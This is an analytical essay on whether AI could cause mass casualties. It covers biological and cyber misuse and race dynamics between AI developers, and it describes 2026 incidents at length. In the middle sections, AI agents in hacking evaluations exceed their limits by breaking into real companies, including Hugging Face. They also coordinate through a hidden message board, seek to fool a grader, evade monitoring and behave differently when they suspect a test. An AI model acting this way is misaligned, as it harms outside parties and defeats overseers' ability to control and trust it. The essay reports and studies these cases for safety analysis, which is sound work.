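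Attackers also face physical obstacles. In the Portside article, Jetelina and her fellow epidemiologist Claire Dillavou say that AI mainly helps people acquire knowledge faster, and that someone still has to grow and handle dangerous organisms. They also argue that it is hard for a virus to be both very lethal and very contagious, because a virus that kills its host quickly has less chance to spread. This makes an extinction-level disease hard to design, but a much less lethal disease could still cause mass casualties. If a disease infected 200 million people and killed one in 200 of them, a million would die.

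Sceptics also complain about the quality of the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urges governments to use well-controlled experiments to establish precisely how AI would lead to physical harm before they require tests that lack a sound theory or method. The Active Site experiment strengthened that complaint because it was well controlled and found a much smaller effect than most experts had predicted.

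This evidence makes a strong case that ordinary people with chatbots were not about to cause a pandemic in 2025. It is a weaker guide to the future, because two of the barriers depend on what models can't yet do. In October 2026, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported his warning alongside new results from the AI Security Institute, whose testers found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish. Rodriguez and colleagues found roughly the same gap in the older transcripts, and it appears to be narrowing.

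The sceptics and the pessimists also give more similar advice than their tone suggests. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching the five cases, but Gounder quotes him as saying that its efforts were voluntary and that no federal policy requires developers to test for such dangers. Someone who trusts the existing barriers has good reason to want them to be compulsory.

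### Cyberattacks and conventional weapons

Criminals and spies already use AI to attack computers. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security software had detected its tools and rebuilt them if it had. Suspected members of an extortion group used Claude to steal data from a technology provider, an airline and other companies. In most of these operations, people chose the targets and AI did much of the work.

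These methods have spread quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it had found the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and anyone can now download software that reproduces much of it. The targets include essential services. Suspected extortionists who targeted an energy company claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

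No death appears to have been publicly traced to an AI-assisted cyberattack. The incidents that Anthropic describes ended in stolen data and demands for money. But deaths from cyberattacks are hard to trace. In 2024, criminals disabled a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital took about a year to confirm that the delay in testing had contributed to a patient's death. An attack on hospitals, power or water could kill a number of people through similar delays and breakdowns, and nobody would recognise the deaths as killings at the time.

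Reaching thousands of deaths would be harder. Malicious software can spread between machines as a disease spreads between people, but engineers can disconnect equipment, restore it from backups or run it by hand. The danger is greatest where they can't do so quickly. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a trial with 157 participants for the AI Security Institute on how much AI helps less skilled attackers. According to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, the trial was meant to fill a gap in knowledge about how the added risk is spread among attackers below expert level.

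The clearest evidence of people using AI to build weapons involves rockets and missiles rather than germs or computer viruses. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to work on guided rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. The group already had hardware and experience, and a rocket doesn't spread from victim to victim, but the case shows that some armed groups do want AI's help.

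### The study that would settle most

The most useful next experiment would be a larger repeat of the Active Site trial with current models. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a base rate of 6.6% at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need fewer if participants had more time and more of them finished.

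Trials should also include people with laboratory training. METR calls for work on such trials to begin now, though it acknowledges that experts are harder to recruit and that success at new research is harder to define than success at a known task. Researchers could use harmless stand-ins, as Active Site did, and test each model with and without its safeguards to measure separately how much the model can do and how much the safeguards block.

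METR thinks the main obstacle to running more of these trials is a shortage of people able to run them, not money. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and adding another model once the participants are in place costs comparatively little. METR wants a trial about every six months, since four new frontier models came out while the first was under way. Results that arrive after a release are still useful if the developer can tighten the safeguards, but they come too late for a model that anyone can download and keep.

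After seeing the first results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core sequence if the experiment were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those with only the internet, many of the forecasters would roughly double their estimate of the danger. If the best current models gave neither novices nor trained biologists a noticeable advantage in the laboratory, there would be much less support for the warning that AI will soon put biological weapons within many more people's reach.

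## Could an AI system cause mass casualties on its own?

Misuse starts with someone who wants to do harm. An AI system could also kill many people without anyone wanting it to, but at least four things would have to be true:

1. The system is capable enough, which probably means that it can work for days without direction and find its way round obstacles.
2. It can reach something lethal, such as equipment that keeps people alive or a laboratory that handles dangerous organisms.
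3. It pursues a goal that leads to deaths, either because killing would help or because it carries on regardless of who gets hurt.
4. The people and programs watching it don't notice, or don't stop it in time.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that each step towards disaster needs its own evidence, so proof that AI agents can break into computers doesn't show that they could or would kill people. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns break-ins, the biggest of which was at Hugging Face.

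### What OpenAI's agents did

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were told that any other method would count as a failure, and they were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do.

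METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the test designers' estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in software they shared. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

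The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated grader would check how they had got each flag. Hundreds of them therefore began looking for ways to fool the grader, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they mainly wanted clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on a search for solutions to the tasks. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without the attack by handing in the flags they already had.

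Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and took part anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. One agent paused because it thought it shouldn't harm a real outside company. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the group. A few refused to take part, and one rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it would mean manipulating a real person.

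The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used four accounts on four other services, according to The Decoder. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

### How people found out

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the breach three days later, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI acknowledged that month that Hugging Face's staff and AI agents had already detected and stopped the activity on their systems when the two companies made contact. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't connect its test with the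 breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since 12 May, and an OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On 4 July, agents overloaded the shared software and caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the messages, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and the agents built a new board within about a day.

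The attack ended partly by luck. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, stopped early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. METR doesn't know why, but suspects some outside process killed them unexpectedly.

OpenAI has since locked away the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack and tightened the isolation of its test systems. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models at or above a certain level of ability. It ran its current monitor on the old records and found that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It is also training models to stop and report when a task is broken.

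METR acknowledges weaknesses in its account. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more records than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it misled them. They also couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version, though METR says it explains any omission important to its conclusions. The agents' messages, OpenAI's records and Hugging Face's timeline support the basic story, so it is probably right, but METR's descriptions of what motivated particular agents are less certain.

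### Claude's break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, and in August Anthropic found a fourth that the first search had missed. In each case, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access. An outside company had built the tests, and a mistake in the setup left the connection open.

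- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, broke in and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
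- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's system. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abandon its task.

At first Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, as their instructions implied. In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may also have stopped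 only by luck, because it kept attacking in most of its reruns.

Anthropic now attributes Claude's behaviour to recklessness in pursuing a narrow task and to what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that Claude had worked with other agents, hidden its actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. In those respects, Claude's behaviour was milder than that of OpenAI's agents.

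Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this may understate the risk because many of those runs may never have had a working connection. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar test, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One of these was the deception of software maintainers that Christiano cites. The sample is small, though, and Mythos 5 seems unusually reckless among Claude models.

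The problem also occurs outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved American government websites, and Anthropic says the known effects were minimal. According to The Decoder, METR had also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before its work at OpenAI.

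### How often newer models misbehave

Anthropic has since built a test of how models behave when they find a way out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In the test, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), the model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Nobody tells it to leave or gives it permission to use what is outside. The test has more than 1,700 scenarios, and the models run without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

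Help Net Security reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2, released that month, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) summarises the fuller results, which separate reaching outside the sandbox from making unjustified use of what is there. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but made unjustified use of what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

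This is a large improvement over a few months, although Anthropic doesn't fully know what caused it. Telling a model what kind of sandbox it is in, and that it should stop and report if it lacks permission, also reduced attempts to reach outside it by 68 to 96%.

These results don't show how likely an accident is in ordinary use, because the test puts models in situations chosen to reveal bad behaviour. But low rates can matter because companies run so many agents. If one run in a thousand went seriously wrong, a batch of 50,000 runs would contain about 50 serious failures. At OpenAI, the failures also spread from one agent to another, which a test of agents working alone would miss.

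### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will make it look safer than it is. As an invented example, suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in half of the rest. It would misbehave in only 2% of test cases, but could misbehave close to 50% of the time in real use.

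A model can also behave worse when it suspects that its surroundings are simulated. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. On the real internet, they might have held back, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

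Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by measuring how much suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic looked for signs of it inside Mythos 5.2 and concluded that suspicion had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit records. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the safety report for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse. Until Anthropic provides one, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that its models behave better in this test, but weaker evidence about how they behave elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, but lists undetected awareness of testing among the limits of that argument.

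### Warning or engineering fault?

Amodei treats the Hugging Face incident as an early form of something much worse, and partly bases his case for pacing on it. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

Others see a failure of ordinary engineering. In eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*, Andrew Chipman of the security company ProCircular said the test systems should have been physically separate from the public internet. The case for this view is strong. OpenAI gave its agents a hacking task, turned off some protections, included tasks that nobody could solve and didn't run its monitors. It later found that running the models with the software and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's incidents would probably not have happened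 if somebody had checked the internet connection.

These faults explain how the agents got so far, but not why so many joined an attack they had recognised as wrong. Training seems to be part of the reason. OpenAI found that both unauthorised communication and probing of its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded the probing.

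Anthropic tested a similar explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 real training tasks that it could cheat on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the resulting model attacked simulated companies, tried to evade safety monitoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Before this training, the model did nothing so severe. Faulty training tasks can therefore produce a model that would do serious harm for a high score. Better engineering can prevent some of that, but engineers have to find the faulty tasks first. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems in the spring, and acknowledged that it had missed others.

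The two readings therefore overlap on much of the cause but differ on whether engineers will keep finding such faults before models become capable enough for a mistake to kill people. The improvement since Mythos 5 supports the optimists. But Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

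### From a computer intrusion to deaths

The evidence is strongest that human oversight can fail. OpenAI's agents exchanged unauthorised messages for almost ten weeks before the company understood what was happening. Anthropic didn't discover the January incident until August, and two of the organisations Claude broke into didn't notice until Anthropic told them. Still, in most of these cases the monitoring was missing or incomplete, which is easier to fix than monitoring that a system has learned to defeat.

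There is also good evidence of some of the necessary abilities. Agents worked for days, divided up the labour and found previously unknown security flaws. According to the Associated Press, the *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that current systems showed early signs of relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The report predates the summer's incidents.

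An AI system that killed thousands of people over several days would probably have to stay in control after people noticed and made a determined effort to shut it down. The evidence that AI systems could do this is much weaker than the evidence for the other abilities. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some of the remaining agents assumed there was a fault and decided to wait, and one told the others that its credentials no longer worked. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself out of its test environment.

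An AI system would also need access to lethal equipment. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved research computers, company databases and online accounts, and there is no report that an agent reached the controls of a power station, a weapon or a laboratory. Breaking into an organisation's computers doesn't necessarily give an intruder control of its machinery. A biological attack would require robots or human helpers. Access may become easier, since Anthropic has begun to let some laboratories and manufacturers try a standard for AI agents that operate physical devices.

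The least supported premise is that a system would knowingly kill people. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and killing somebody would not have helped. Anthropic reports that its researchers have seen models take harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail and murder. It also reports substantial progress since then on the blackmail tests. METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Their willingness to attack a company is weak evidence about whether they would have cut the power to a hospital, especially since some objected even to sending a misleading email.

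An accident would not require that willingness. The outage at OpenAI on 4 July was a side effect of too many agents using the same software. If agents got into a hospital network or an ambulance dispatch system and caused a similar outage, people could die, and the deaths could reach dozens if staff were slow to restore the system. An accident could therefore reach California's threshold of 50 much more easily than OpenAI's threshold of thousands. To kill thousands, it would probably have to disable many essential services at once, for longer than their backups lasted.

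Extinction would require far more. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live in so many places and conditions that even an unprecedented disaster would normally leave survivors who could adapt. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, survive and recover would fail, and the break-ins of 2026 provide almost no evidence about that.

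## Does a careful developer at the frontier lower the danger?

Anthropic's defence depends on comparing the world as it is with a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Amodei claims that a company run the right way makes the total risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. The usual reason given is that others would build the technology anyway, so a careful company takes a place that a careless one would have filled.

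But a new company also gives its rivals a reason to hurry, because it hires researchers, attracts investors and finds out what customers will pay for. The total danger falls only if the newcomer's caution reduces it more than this extra speed increases it.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose one company will build the first system able to cause a disaster, and each company's chance of being the one equals its share of the field. The existing companies would carry a 20% chance of disaster. A careful newcomer would carry 10%, and it takes a quarter of the field. If nothing else changes, the total is:

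(0.75 × 20%) + (0.25 × 10%) = 17.5%

The newcomer has lowered the danger by 2.5 percentage points, so its net effect is still to reduce the danger if the extra competition raises everyone's risk, its own included, by less than that. If competition adds one point, the total is 18.5%, compared with 20% without the newcomer. If it adds four, the total rises to 21.5%.

Even a perfectly safe newcomer would lower the total risk only to 15%, because three quarters of the field would be as dangerous as before. Improving the rivals would lower it further. If the careful company's example cut their risk from 20% to 16%, the total would be 14.5%, and the company would do more harm than good only if extra speed added more than 5.5 points. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on whether other companies copy its precautions.

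The example also assumes that only the first dangerous system matters. That may be true of an AI takeover, but it fits misuse poorly, since a terrorist can use any capable model. If the existing companies together carried a 20% risk and the newcomer carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%. A careful newcomer would therefore increase the total risk unless it drove out or reformed some of the others.

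### What happens to caution in a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. The teams' "enmity" ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to do so itself, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

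When every team knows how skilled the others are, the leader's best choice of safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. But if a newcomer arrives close behind and shrinks the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster at full enmity rises to 90%.

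In this version of the model, a newcomer that stays far behind makes little difference, but one near the front leaves the leader little room for caution. Anthropic is near the front, where leads are short. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

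Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can rise as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for developers publishing more, though the finding applies to information about how advanced a company's models are, not about how to make them safe.

The model leaves out the benefit Amodei claims. It assumes that safety only slows a team down, that teams can't learn precautions from one another, and that no government can intervene. It supports the worry that a careful company speeds up its rivals, but it can't show whether the company also makes them more careful.

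### Which precautions other companies copied

The history of safety frameworks is the best evidence that good practice spreads. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Other developers later published frameworks based on the same idea, that a company should name dangerous capabilities in advance and link each one to safeguards.

| Document | First published | Main differences from Anthropic's policy |
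|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Rated each kind of risk separately instead of putting the whole model on one ladder of safety levels |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | If safeguards weren't ready, left open whether to pause or to add other precautions |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Started from the disasters a model might enable, and judged whether it would make them possible |
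| xAI's Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Relied more on scores in standard tests |

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, but it may not have been the main reason such frameworks spread. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea. The British government asked companies for their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks. California later made frameworks compulsory for large developers. Anthropic's example probably made all this easier, since officials could point to a company that had written such a policy and stayed in business.

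Companies can also copy a rival's safety framework more easily than its caution. OpenAI had a framework throughout the months when its agents were leaving one another unauthorised messages. Companies also adopted similar exceptions. In October 2024, Anthropic said in a note added to its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. OpenAI included a similar provision in its revised framework six months later.

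### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. If a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop scaling up until they were. The policy had some effect in May 2025, when Anthropic applied the third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices with biological or chemical weapons.

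Version 3, which came out in February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic presents those recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", and writes that the risks to society "depend on the actions of many developers". The other main changes were as follows:

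- For new capabilities, a requirement for a "strong argument" that the risk is low replaced the fixed safety levels.
- Anthropic would hold back for safety if it had a significant lead. If rivals had strong safeguards, it would aim to match them.
- Cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons dropped off the list of dangers that the policy covers.
- Anthropic would publish a safety roadmap, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.
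- If Anthropic went ahead mainly because it added little to a risk that others were already creating, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may become less safe. It gives the same reason for its own existence. Defenders of the change add that nobody could write sensible thresholds years in advance, and that employees will describe risks more frankly if a bad report doesn't automatically block a release.

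Critics object that the old policy was valuable because it bound the company. Some people had taken jobs at Anthropic or supported it because of that commitment. Under version 3, Anthropic decides whether its argument is strong, and a company under commercial pressure can usually find an argument that convinces it. Critics also complain that Anthropic asks the whole industry to meet standards that it doesn't promise to meet on its own.

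The weaker promise in version 3 soon mattered. Constantin reports that in the autumn Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The earlier policy would have required Anthropic to have matching safeguards before going further once it met a threshold of this kind, whereas version 3 required it to explain the risk and its response. Anthropic then delayed its next training run, partly to protect the model better against theft. This showed some of the caution that the old policy would have demanded, but Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself.

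I think this is strong evidence that competition weakens companies' promises. Anthropic was the company most committed to the idea of a binding policy, and it gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason for loosening its own. The episode is weaker evidence that competition has made Anthropic's models more dangerous, because a company can keep working on safety after dropping a promise to stop development.

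### After the call to slow down

The employees who called in July for tools to slow AI development wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort.

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Amodei published his essay the next day. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Karpf notes that Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, as did Altman and Hassabis. But agreeing that the industry should slow down commits a company to little unless it says by how much.

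In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, some of the work had restarted, but its largest planned run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, called this a shift of resources towards safety. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after agents had reached government websites without authorisation. This pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The public did not learn that training had restarted until 23 October, when OpenAI also said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

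The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's research, but the precautions still took resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour.

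Outsiders have trouble telling a pause for safety from a pause for other reasons. 刘 quotes some readers who suspected that companies might start using safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position loses less by training fewer models. The security failures were real, so I doubt the pauses were a pretence, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the slowdown was due to safety.

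Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI continued to release models, at least seven in less than three months, though not all of them advanced the frontier. Google DeepMind released four in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers had trained some of these models before the September essay, so the count is weak evidence of how fast they were training new ones by November. But it does show that endorsing a slower pace had not yet visibly slowed releases.

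When Anthropic announced its own training delay on 30 November, it was also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including some senior people who had been making its models more capable, Constantin reports. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how intelligent AI systems may become (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). By then both companies had voluntarily accepted some delay, which is more than the simplest race model would predict. But the longest delay was about six weeks, and no two companies had agreed to delay together.

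### METR's desk at Anthropic

Anthropic kept its promise to admit outside evaluators. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. The other companies have made a looser promise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

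Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their published conclusions. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Some critics think this arrangement is worse than useless. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

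Karpf objects that evaluators may not want to offend a company they hope to work for. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money to apply for one eventually. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron was a major client of Andersen's. Anthropic's criteria address that problem by excluding evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially, but they can't prevent friendship or ambition from influencing an evaluator.

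METR's first reports from inside give some support to both sides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, and Anthropic had not accepted this at the time. METR published the disagreement on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, which suggests that it was not just trying to please the company.

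On the same day, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic explained that the deleted material "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is sensible and fits Armstrong and his colleagues' finding that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same explanation. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

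METR can therefore contradict Anthropic in public, which is useful, but it can't stop a training run or a release. The defence of the arrangement is that evaluators are there to find out what is happening. If companies ever agree to slow down, each will need somebody inside the others to confirm it, and evaluators who already know the systems could start at once. Amodei and Karpf both think the government should require outside scrutiny, but they disagree about how useful voluntary scrutiny is in the meantime. I think it is worth having, because METR's disagreement about the threshold would otherwise have stayed inside the company, but a METR review should be less reassuring than a regulator's approval.

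### If one leading company stopped

News Times' *AI could soon improve without human intervention, Anthropic says* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. A sceptic quoted by Scientific American doubted that rivals would follow, and thought Musk would never slow down, let alone China. Musk endorsed a slower pace three months later but has not yet shown that he meant it.

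Stopping now is also different from never having started. In the invented example, if the careful company's arrival raised everyone's risk by three points, the total would be 20.5%, slightly worse than the original 20%, and the company should never have entered. If it now leaves, its quarter of the field returns to companies with a 20% risk, but its discoveries, its former employees and the investors it attracted don't disappear. If two of the three added points remain, the total rises to 22%.

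A company whose founding was a mistake could therefore still be right to stay. But leaving could also be the better choice, because it might persuade governments or rivals to be more careful. In this example, they would only have to lower their risk by a little over 1.5 points for that to be true. A well-known company giving up hundreds of billions of dollars because it thought its product too dangerous would get attention, so an effect that large is conceivable, though nobody knows what its actual size would be. The moral objection to endangering people because others would do it anyway doesn't depend on these calculations.

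OpenAI stopped parts of its work twice and still had one of the leading models in November, which is a little evidence that a leading company can pause for a few weeks without falling behind. It doesn't follow that a company could pause for a year and keep its influence. No one can tell whether OpenAI's example made Anthropic's later delay more likely.

#### The argument about China

Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first is a much stronger case against stopping every American company than against stopping one. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be ahead of their Chinese rivals, and the United States would lose little of its lead. A defender of Anthropic could reply that the remaining leaders might be less careful or less secure, but that reply concerns differences between American companies rather than competition with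 China.

If all the American companies slowed down, the size of their lead would matter a great deal. In the race model, a country that is a year ahead can spend several months on safety and still be first. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues similarly in his November essay that the United States is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei now supports three chip-control bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

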